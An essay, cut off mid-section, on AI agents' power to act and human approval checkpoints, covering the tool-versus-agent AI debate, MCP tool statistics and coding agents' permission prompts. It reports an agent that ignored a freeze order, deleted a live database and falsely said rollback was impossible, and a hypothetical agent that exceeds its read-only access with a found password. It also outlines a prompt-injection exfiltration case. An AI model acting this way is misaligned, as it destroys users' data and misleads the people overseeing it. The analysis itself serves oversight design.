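# How AI systems gain the power to act in the world, and what human approval before action changes

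## What execution power is and where a human checkpoint can stand

Execution power is the ability of a machine system to change something outside itself without a person carrying out the change. A thermostat has a little of it, since it switches a boiler on and off. The first widely used chatbots had almost none, because they only produced text, and a reader had to act on it for anything else to happen. Many systems that run on the same kind of model now send messages, edit files, move money and operate machines. One common safeguard is human approval, a rule that a person must agree before the system's action takes effect.

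### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out its old customer records. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions and their results return to it. The model itself only ever produces text. Around it sits ordinary software, which engineers call the harness. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that a practical agent is better understood as a model operating inside a harness than as a model with some extras attached. The deletion then runs roughly like this:

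1. The harness sends the model the request, along with a list of the tools it can call: say, one that shows how the database is laid out and one that runs a command on it.
2. The model asks for the layout. The harness fetches it, and the layout includes a column for each customer's last login.
3. The model writes a command: `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2023-01-01'`.
4. The harness takes that text, opens a connection with a username and password that it holds on the company's behalf, and sends the command.
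5. The database checks whether this account has the right to delete rows. It does. 48,000 rows disappear, the count goes back to the model, and the model reports that the job is done.

Nobody at the company typed the command, saw it, or decided that "old" should mean "has not logged in since 2023". That definition also includes customers who pay a yearly invoice and never log in.

The deletion needed a tool that can delete, credentials that the database accepts, and no required stop between the command and its effect. If any one of these is missing, the rows are not deleted. With a tool that only reads, the model can only list the old accounts. If the database account has only read rights, the database will refuse any deletion command the model writes. And if the harness holds every deletion for a person's approval, the command will not run without it.

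OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a security organisation's list of the main risks in language-model software, traces damaging actions to nearly the same ingredients: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. (The 2026 list ranks this risk third, up from sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.) OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's e-mail through a plug-in that can also send mail. An attacker sends the user a message with hidden instructions, which make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. A read-only plug-in or a read-only login would make this impossible. Requiring the user to press "send" on every draft might also prevent it, but that relies on the user to read the draft.

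A case much like the records example happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform for building software. An agent was working on a project for SaaStr, a community for software founders, and the user had repeatedly told it to freeze all changes. On the ninth day of the build, it ran a command directly against the live database and wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists three weaknesses in the setup: the freeze was only an instruction, which the model could ignore; one credential opened both the development database and the live one; and no person saw the exact command before it ran.

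The user had issued an order to stop, but nothing in the software enforced it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends building the approval requirement into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" one that exists only in its prompt.

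### What an agent can do, and what it may do unasked

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy, two properties that are easily confused. The action space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved. A programming agent that can search and read every file on its own initiative, but change none, has a small action space and considerable autonomy. One that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has a larger action space and little autonomy. The agent in the records example had a large action space and considerable autonomy.

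An agent's tools determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which let an agent change its surroundings by, for example, sending, paying, deleting or moving something. It estimates that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Some action tools have one narrow function, such as transferring a cryptocurrency. Others control a browser or run arbitrary code, which makes the action space hard to specify because it includes most of what a person could do at the same computer. A rule that guards a "delete record" tool does not cover the same deletion made through a general command line.

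Autonomy, by contrast, is largely a setting. Stein points out that it depends on how people configure a system, not on which tools it has. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a parameter of the harness that an operator can adjust for each task, each tool or a whole organisation. In an afternoon, an operator can therefore switch the same model from needing approval for every command to needing it for none, without retraining it or giving it new abilities.

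### Where a checkpoint can stand

A checkpoint pauses an action before it takes effect so that a person can approve or refuse it. The checkpoint's position determines what that person sees.

The reviewer sees the command itself directly before each action, ideally with the number of rows it would affect and a few sample names. This is the most a reviewer can know in advance, and it requires a moment of attention for every command. The check works only if the approved command is the one that runs. Binding ties an approval to one exact action, so a changed action needs a new approval and a refused one cannot run. If the model changes 2023 to 2024 in the command after the reviewer has approved it, the earlier approval no longer counts.

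A checkpoint before a whole plan requires one decision instead of dozens. The manager reads "export the old accounts, store a copy, delete them, send a report" and approves it or, as IMDA suggested for complex cases in the framework's first version, edits it before the agent starts. But the manager doesn't approve details that the plan leaves open, such as which accounts count as "old". In an example from UT Austin's slides, an agent told to fix some grades and notify everyone works out which grades to change, what values to enter and whom to notify while it is already executing.

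A checkpoint can also stand much earlier, before a developer trains a system further or releases it. Reviewers have no command to examine yet, so they use test results to decide whether a system with these abilities should go ahead at all. A refusal or a mistaken approval applies to every later action at once. Developers also run agents with working tools during training and testing, so an agent can affect the outside world before it reaches a checkpoint just before release.

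In practice organisations rarely check everything, so they have to sort. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate in which some rules block dangerous actions outright, others let low-risk actions through, and a person receives whatever is left. The sorting goes by how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, described such a scheme to IMDA for its own IT requests:

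| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets, status inquiries | act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample afterwards |
| 30% | corrections to accounts and data mappings | diagnose and propose; an engineer signs off before anything runs |
| 10% | production deployments, security changes | nothing |

These are the company's own figures. The case study shows how a firm can divide the work, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't judge how well the division performs. UT Austin's slides would put deleting customer records in the strictest class, which requires either approval from two people or an emergency procedure with stronger logging.

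A checkpoint's position in the software can also leave gaps. A permission prompt in the harness covers only actions that pass through the harness. If the company writes a nightly script that calls the database directly, no prompt appears, and nobody would be there to answer one. UT Austin advises that the builder must write the approval step into such a program and must never treat an operator's absence as consent, so the deletion waits until morning. OWASP recommends placing authorisation in the downstream system, here the database, so that every request meets the same test regardless of its route.

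### Permission in advance, review afterwards, and undo

Several other arrangements involve a person but still leave the action unchecked when it takes effect. One is a standing permission, an approval given once that covers later actions nobody reviews individually. For example, a manager might tick "always allow" for deletions from the customer table. If one of those deletions later does harm, the manager will have approved the whole class of commands before the harmful one existed.

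Human review can prevent harm only if it happens before an action takes effect. According to OWASP, logging and monitoring will not prevent excessive agency, though they can limit the damage. Review can still work as a checkpoint after a command runs, as long as its effect is not yet final. Many databases, for example, can carry out a deletion provisionally, show how many records it affects, and wait for someone to confirm or cancel before the records are permanently removed.

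Undoing an action can't always repair its effects. Restoring last night's backup brings back the 48,000 rows, but it doesn't recall the automatic e-mails that told 48,000 people their accounts were closed. IMDA similarly notes that a change is hard to reverse once it has triggered later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent's own account is evidently a poor guide to whether the damage is permanent. In the Replit case, the agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

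The case for a human checkpoint rests on actions that are hard to undo or cannot be fully undone. Later review may be enough for actions that are easy to reverse completely, such as a password reset.

### How the power arrives when nobody decides on it

Few companies, if asked, would let a program delete customer records without approval, but they can end up doing so through one of three default pathways. In a default pathway, a system gains execution power through ordinary incentives and settings, without anyone deciding on the end result.

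Sometimes people grant the power directly. An engineer connects the agent to the live database because the task needs its data, and for convenience uses the login at hand, which also lets the agent delete data. OWASP's examples are all of this kind: a plug-in chosen for reading documents that can also delete them, or a database account that can insert, update and delete when the task only requires reading. A checkpoint is relatively easy to add here because whoever sets up the connection can add one at the same time.

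An agent can also gain power as its users gradually remove the checkpoint they started with. At first the agent asks for approval before every action. After twenty harmless requests the user might allow all reading, a week later all editing, and eventually everything within the project. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, but the same user might well have refused to grant all these permissions on the first day. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval, and experienced users grant more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

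Finally, an agent can gain power that nobody granted it. Suppose the company gave the agent a read-only account, but the agent can also read a configuration file that contains an administrator's password. The agent is still trying to clear old records, so it uses the password to delete them. This can happen without anyone intending harm. If the approval step is attached to the agent's own account, the deletion doesn't trigger it, because the deletion runs under the administrator's account.

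### The person at the checkpoint

Even a well-placed checkpoint depends on the person who answers it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. Huang and Zhou describe users who end up clicking "approve" by reflex. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking, and IMDA warns that it is strongest where the system has been reliable. Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect a person's answer to the first request of the day, and it may get worse as the agent improves.

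An automated reviewer is a program, often another AI model, that decides in a person's place whether an action may proceed. Unlike a person, it does not get bored, but it may misjudge the same things as the agent it reviews. A useful measure for both human and automated reviewers is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer stops. Overall accuracy can be misleading when harmful actions are rare. If 5 commands in 1,000 are harmful, a reviewer that approves all 1,000 is right 99.5% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. Refusing all 1,000 would catch every harmful command but also halt the work, so the number of harmless actions refused matters too.

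Two separate questions remain about any checkpoint. One is whether it stops harmful actions at the speed and volume at which people really use it, and the other is whether people will keep it despite pressure to remove it. That pressure is considerable because every checkpoint takes time. Even IMDA, which recommends checkpoints, considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

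## The proposal that AI should only advise, and what was built instead

The broadest serious proposal for human approval covers every action a machine could take. The machine works out the best action and reports it, and a person decides whether to carry it out. Writers on AI risk call such a system a tool AI, in contrast to an agent AI, which carries out the action itself. Because a tool AI cannot act, its owner never has to sort risky actions from harmless ones or keep track of which login can delete things. People discussed the idea in detail between 2011 and 2014, when no existing system could test it.

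### Karnofsky's proposal

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across all intellectual tasks, would pursue goals by acting in the world. Its researchers wanted to work out in advance how to make those goals safe. Karnofsky doubted that an AGI had to act at all. He debated this by phone and e-mail with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who defended the institute's work, and they agreed to publish the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

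Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, the program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, and the best one appears on the screen. The driver can rule out a road, ask again, or ignore the answer. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way, and he sketched it in a few lines of code. The heart of the sketch is one calculation:

`best action = the action a in A that maximises U(f(a, D))`

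A is the list of possible actions and D is a fixed body of data. The function f predicts the outcome of an action, and U scores that outcome by what the user asked for. The program ends with a command to report the best action. Replacing "report" with "execute" turns the program into an agent. On this view, all the difficult thinking happens before the last line, so leaving that line to a person does not make the system less intelligent.

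Karnofsky set out the idea again in May 2012, in a long public critique of the institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part about tools, in which he claims that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. His examples include Google Search, Siri and IBM's Watson, which answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily display its top candidates with a score for each. In the earlier e-mails, he had also written that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless somebody connects the car to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected people to make such connections only once they were very confident that doing so was safe.

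In the exchange with Tallinn, he called a tool AGI enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Any checkpoint that the user controls can stop the machine's mistakes, but it can't prevent the user from deliberately using the machine to do harm.

Karnofsky also allowed exceptions to his own rule. Some critics had objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool could propose what to collect, and that people could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly worked as intended. Dropping a review step amounts to giving the tool standing permission, so even Karnofsky expected human review to decrease with experience.

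### Tallinn's loop and Yudkowsky's reply

Tallinn's main worry was that the arrangement would be easy to undo. Somebody could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step and carries it out. His example was a program that keeps querying the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably work. The harness of today's agents has the same basic design as Tallinn's master program.

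Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about whether competition would matter. Tallinn described several groups running such systems against one another, each under strategic pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly relevant, because the first reckless owner to switch on such a machine would probably win outright. The market of 2026 is closer to Tallinn's picture, with several companies competing to sell similar models. Near the end of the exchange, Karnofsky attributed most of their disagreement to philosophy and to guesses about how people would use a particular sort of AI, more than to computer science.

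Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered later in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Much of his reply concerns whether a person could judge what the tool reports. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can verify by thought alone that the protein will fold as predicted, so the person who approves the plan does so on faith.

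Yudkowsky thought that the obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, would create another problem, because a program that selects explanations for their effect on the reader is optimising the reader's reaction. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain, and the patient despairs and ends his life. This meets the request, because the disease is gone at no cost.

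How much this matters depends on whether anyone can test the result on a small scale. A laboratory can make the protein and examine it, even if nobody can predict its shape unaided. Karnofsky proposed something similar in the comments under the reply. People would print the plan, question the program about its consequences, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, carry out the plan by other means, and repeat. After enough good results, he added, more automation might make sense. Yudkowsky answered that the main problem was in computing the plan, before anything was printed. Karnofsky had used AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, as his example. AIXI predicts what it will sense next by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody can tell which things in the world those programs refer to. Its owner can therefore give it a goal about its own sensor readings, but not about the outside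 world.

Today's language models take requests and write plans in ordinary English, so a person can at least state the goal and read the answer. A readable plan may still leave out a consequence the reader would have cared about, and there is some practical evidence that readers miss such things. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern writes that OpenAI had trouble using human ratings to train GPT-3 and GPT-4 because answers that were fluent but wrong, or outside the raters' knowledge, easily fooled them.

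Yudkowsky also offered counterexamples to Karnofsky's claim about defaults. A computer reallocates memory without asking its user, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without a prompt, and a factory robot doesn't flash lights on a worker's bracelet to suggest the next movement. He argued that people overestimate how much software consults them because they only see the part that does, and that in most cases getting human advice takes too much time or effort or adds too little.

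He seems right about software in general, but his examples are narrow. Engineers test a fuel controller for years before anyone drives the car, and it can only adjust the fuel. Such examples show that people will forgo approving each action when they know the range of possible actions in advance, but not that they would do so for a general planner.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had given substantial thought to what, and how much, is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but hadn't made much progress on saying it precisely.

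### What it costs to wait for a person

Gwern argues that tool AIs lose to agents twice over: agents are worth more economically, and they also end up more intelligent. The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

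`1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)`

However fast the machine gets, the overall speedup can never exceed 1/h, where h is the share of current decision time spent waiting for a person. In Gwern's example, a trading program that spends half of each decision waiting for a person can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

This pressure grows as machines improve. Suppose an agent needs nine minutes to prepare a website change and a person needs one minute to approve it.

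| Agent's work | Person's approval | Total | Speed-up from dropping the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 54 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute 54 seconds | 2.1 times |
| 5.4 seconds | 1 minute | about 65 seconds | 12 times |

The person's speed and the risk of the work are the same in every row, but approval goes from taking a barely noticeable share of the time to taking more than nine-tenths of it. A company that was happy to keep the checkpoint in the first year could find it intolerable in the third without having become any less careful.

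Gwern adds that the person's contribution may shrink too. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves the program suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and that today the human mainly prepares openings. People who rely on a system also lose the skill they would need to check it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation everywhere.

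The argument has limits. Amdahl's law applies when the process stops until the person answers. If the agent can do other work while it waits, or if one person can review several agents in turn, the delay matters much less. Human review also matters little when another step is much slower. Gwern describes an AI that picks promising drug candidates for doctors to test in patients. Clinical trials take years, so a week of human review before each one adds almost nothing to the total time. Chess is also an unusually favourable case for machines, because the rules determine who won. A person who reviews the deletion of customer records may know something the agent was never told, such as which customers pay yearly and never log in.

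Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but predicts that the pressure to adopt them will persist. That pressure is strongest for quick, frequent, cheap actions and weakest for slow, expensive ones, which often include the actions that most need a checkpoint.

### Whether agents also become more intelligent

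Gwern also claims that an adviser can't be as good as an agent even at giving advice, because a system that chooses what to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one that only uses the data people give it. This is a bigger problem for the tool proposal than having to wait for people, which a society could decide to accept.

A program can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. A program given test results at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand of them to locate that point to within a degree. If it can choose each test, it picks the middle of the remaining range every time and needs about ten. In general, the number of examples needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining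 error. Gwern cites this result for toy problems, and real gains are usually smaller.

According to the essay, the same pattern appears at every level of machine learning. Attention mechanisms let a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Other methods let it spend longer on hard questions, choose its own training examples or search for a better design for itself. The best-known case is the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that no human game contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength. A program trained only on human games may also respond poorly to strategies so bad that no human plays them, because its training data contains no examples of them.

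There is also a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best agent can do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever action helps. The proof is correct if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. But it compares only the performance of the best possible systems. It doesn't show how large the difference is, and it leaves out the harm an agent does while it is still learning.

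The larger difficulty is that "action" covers very different things in Gwern's evidence. Nothing outside the computer changes when a system attends to one part of a picture, chooses training examples from a stored collection, or plays Go against itself a million times. None of this is execution power, and a rule that machines may only advise would not prohibit it. The finished AlphaGo can show its preferred move to a person, who then places the stone. Most of Gwern's evidence, which comes largely from research in the 2010s, therefore supports *training* systems to make choices, but it doesn't show that they must act in the world afterwards.

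The claim is stronger for work that no one can simulate well. A system that designs chemical experiments learns faster if it runs them, and one that writes software learns faster if it runs its code and reads the error messages. Karnofsky had allowed a tool some safe, predetermined ways of collecting data, such as queries to a Google service. The two positions differ here in how many such steps a person would have to approve one at a time, and in how much learning the system loses while it waits.

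Gwern also denies that Google Maps is a clear example of a tool. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and learns from the resulting traffic. Thousands of drivers follow the program's directions without question, which changes the traffic it was predicting, sometimes for the worse. YouTube's recommendations are similar. Its engineers moved from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which accounts for how a recommendation affects later viewing. One of them called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

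In both cases a person still approves every action, by turning the wheel or clicking on the video. But each approval covers only one route or one video, so no driver approves the traffic jam their combined choices cause.

### A plan that makes use of the planner

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found a further problem with planning tools. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014) he asks what the best plan for reaching a goal would look like. Good plans make efficient use of whatever the owner has, such as money, energy and influence. The owner also has the AI itself, which may be more capable than any of these. For almost any goal, then, the highest-scoring plan could be one that sets the AI to work on it as an agent. ("Want" in the title is loose. The argument only needs the plan to score well.)

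The plan could lead to this result without stating it explicitly. It could be a complicated scheme with this side effect, or it could have people constantly consult the tool and do what it recommends, which would in effect make the tool an agent.

Commenters reasonably objected that a tool that receives a limited task and then stops has no reason to start anything further. If someone asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells, for example, it doesn't return the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. He called his argument a toy example, though, and said the real question was how far it applied to realistic systems.

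It depends on what the planner can propose. Google Maps can only propose routes, so it can't propose that it drive the car. A general language model has no such restriction. If a manager asks one how to handle 5,000 refund requests a week, "connect an AI agent to the payment system" is ordinary business advice, and perhaps good advice. The model could suggest it without any hidden motive. The manager reviews the plan and approves it, just as Karnofsky intended, and from then on nobody approves the refunds.

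One of Armstrong's commenters described a more gradual route, asking how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. This doesn't require superhuman planning either, and it is the same gradual process by which people go from "ask me every time" to "always allow".

### The case for prediction without action

None of this shows that advice-only systems are useless or doomed. The reading list in Gwern's essay includes an opposing view, the engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. By Gwern's summary, Drexler argues that specialized tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

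Much of what people want from AI is information. A doctor who receives a correct diagnosis, or an engineer who learns why a bridge design would fail, has most of the benefit before anyone acts. Karnofsky took this point to an extreme in 2011, arguing that anyone who owned a tool AGI could immediately have it cure diseases or invent weapons, and would have little reason to let it act on its own. In cases like these, the prediction is hard to get and comparatively easy to act on, so little is lost by leaving the action to a person.

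Gwern replies that people want results rather than advice, just as they would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. That is true of driving, but less obviously true of a medical decision or a lawsuit, where many people want to hear the options and choose for themselves. Both sides were guessing what users would ask for, and by 2026 there was some data on this.

### How a model reaches a tool

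The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Before it, a developer who wanted a model to use a calendar or a database typically wrote the connecting code for that one pairing. With MCP, the owner of the calendar can publish a small program, an MCP server, that offers its functions in a standard form to any agent that uses the protocol. OpenAI and Google support it too. A request to send an e-mail goes roughly as follows:

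1. A developer adds a mail server of this kind to the agent's harness, often by typing a single command.
2. The harness asks the server which tools it offers. The reply lists each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs. A tool for sending mail might need a recipient, a subject and a text.
3. The harness gives these descriptions to the model, along with the user's request.
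4. The model writes a structured message that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
5. The harness passes this message to the server, which contacts the mail service using credentials the user has supplied. The e-mail goes out, and a confirmation returns to the model.

Through the fourth step, the model has only reported an action, and the fifth step executes it. A harness can pause between the two to ask a person for approval, but the exchange works equally well without the pause. Karnofsky's distinction between "report" and "execute" is now a setting in this software. It has also become easy to connect a model to something it can act on, such as the car in his example.

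### What 177,436 tools show

Developers publish many MCP servers openly, so researchers can see which kinds of tools they build and install. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 73,338 candidate servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. After he removed duplicates and entries that had no GitHub stars or were not working server definitions, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

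A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in two public software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. The growth came at first mainly from tools for particular programs, and later from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate web pages. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. Over much the same period, total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February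 2026.

Yudkowsky's examples, such as the fuel controller, were machines whose few possible actions engineers had tested in advance. Nobody can do the same for a general-purpose tool such as one that controls a browser. Stein notes that a checkpoint can allow or block a narrow tool with a fixed rule, but someone has to review each use of a general one, and that review becomes arduous as such tools spread.

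AI systems are also helping to build the tools. The share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for over two-thirds of the AI-assisted servers. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave behind, such as a note naming the agent as co-author or a settings file written for it. Developers can delete these traces, so the true share may be higher. But Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if it had even one trace, so the count also includes servers where the agent did very little.

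In 2011, Tallinn predicted that developers would use early AI systems as programmers. Karnofsky bet that they would do so only in clearly safe ways, such as asking for suggestions and considering them. The figures fit Tallinn's prediction, but they can't show how carefully anyone read the code before publishing it.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Stein infers use from downloads, which only show that a server was installed. An automated system that sets up a new virtual machine every hour may install the same server each time, while someone who installs it once and uses it all year counts once. The data also leave out connectors built into products such as Claude's website, servers that run remotely, and anything companies keep private. Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production.

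The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has fifteen tools that click or type and five that read the page, every installation adds fifteen uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. The move towards browser servers could therefore have raised the measured share of action tools by more than agents' actual use of them grew. The share probably did rise, since it also rose among the companies' own tools, but the exact figures of 27% and 65% are less certain.

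Most of the activity is also in one field, software and IT, whose servers account for 90% of downloads. Programmers are unusual users because they know how to install these servers and can often undo a mistake. In other fields, the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, however, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, which looks much like the division of labour Karnofsky had in mind.

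### Which part of the dispute they bear on

The figures count most heavily against Karnofsky's prediction about defaults, which was that people would hesitate before connecting an AI to anything it could act on. Within about fifteen months of the protocol's release, developers were downloading software for making these connections millions of times a month, and companies that own the services were publishing many of the connections themselves. If connecting an AI is neither difficult nor unappealing, limiting it to advice requires something other than people's reluctance.

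The 65% is a share of agent tools, though, so it doesn't count people who only want advice and have no need to install one, such as someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a contract. By late 2025, tool-calling made up only about 15% of the text that models processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, according to a study Stein cites. Half of the published tools only read data. Advice has remained a very large use of AI, as Drexler's side of the argument would suggest, while the use of AI to take actions has also grown.

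The counts don't test Gwern's claim about intelligence, because they don't compare how well systems perform with and without the power to act. They fit the economic argument better, but people might install action tools out of curiosity or because their competitors do, and a download doesn't show why. The counts don't test Armstrong's argument either, since nobody has shown that any of these 19,388 servers exists because a model recommended it.

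The largest gap is that a download doesn't show whether an action tool runs freely or waits for a person's approval every time. Karnofsky could fairly say that an agent that must ask before each action is still close to his proposal, except that the person approves the work instead of doing it. Another survey that Stein cites hints at actual practice. It found that 68% of organisations deploying agents limited them, typically to ten steps at most before a person intervened. An agent can still do a lot of damage in ten steps, since the one that deleted 48,000 customer records took two.

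## How coding agents moved from asking each time to automated review

Companies that run coding agents can count how often the agents ask for permission and how users answer, which download counts can't show. These agents work largely through the command line, where one short line of text can rename a file or erase a disk. Anthropic at first had Claude Code ask its user about nearly every command. Since 14 August 2026, a second AI model has reviewed the agent's actions by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and the user sees far fewer prompts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar automated review, though Codex started from a different arrangement.

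### A prompt for every command

Anthropic originally let Claude Code read files freely but required it to ask before changing a file or running a command, except for a few safe commands such as one that prints text on the screen. Each prompt showed the user the exact command.

A checkpoint this close to the action also interrupts people most often. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent edits two files, runs the tests, installs a missing package, runs the tests again and saves the result. The developer gets six prompts, all for harmless actions, and can't leave the desk in the meantime.

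Codex asked for approval less often because it worked inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. It could read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It needed approval only to go outside the sandbox, for example to contact a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval. At thirty seconds each, those 720 approvals would still take six hours.

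Anthropic later added a sandbox to Claude Code too, and found that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs, and much useful work requires network access.

### How users widened the permissions

Many developers dealt with the prompts by giving standing permissions. In Claude Code, they can write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests, while a broad one might cover any command that starts with `python`. The broad rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords and send data over the internet.

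Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every command outright and another 43% had rules about as broad as the Python one. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of all users had in effect switched off the checkpoint for commands if the percentages cover everyone, and about a quarter had if they cover only users with a rule.

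Other users clicked "don't ask again" or turned on bypass mode, which runs nearly everything without an approval prompt. At least 62% had done one or the other, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The same thing happened at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. Others switched to Full Access, a mode without the sandbox's restrictions. Because they worked at an AI company, these users presumably understood the risks better than most.

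Both companies kept a cautious default during this period, but users gradually widened the permissions themselves to save a few seconds each time. This gave the agents execution power that neither company had given them at the start.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% by 750 sessions, which Anthropic takes as a sign of growing trust.

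Some of it may instead reflect which people become experienced users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

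Interrupting an agent as it works may be a sensible way to supervise code, but it is a weaker protection against harmful actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption also comes after the agent has started. It can prevent twenty minutes of work on the wrong file, but a deletion may finish before anyone can stop it. The longest turns are also hard to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

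Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Anthropic examined individual tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

Anthropic argued from these findings that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product that such rules would slow down. The study also measured what users did but not how much harm followed, so it couldn't show whether the abandoned prompts had been preventing any.

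### A second model in place of the person

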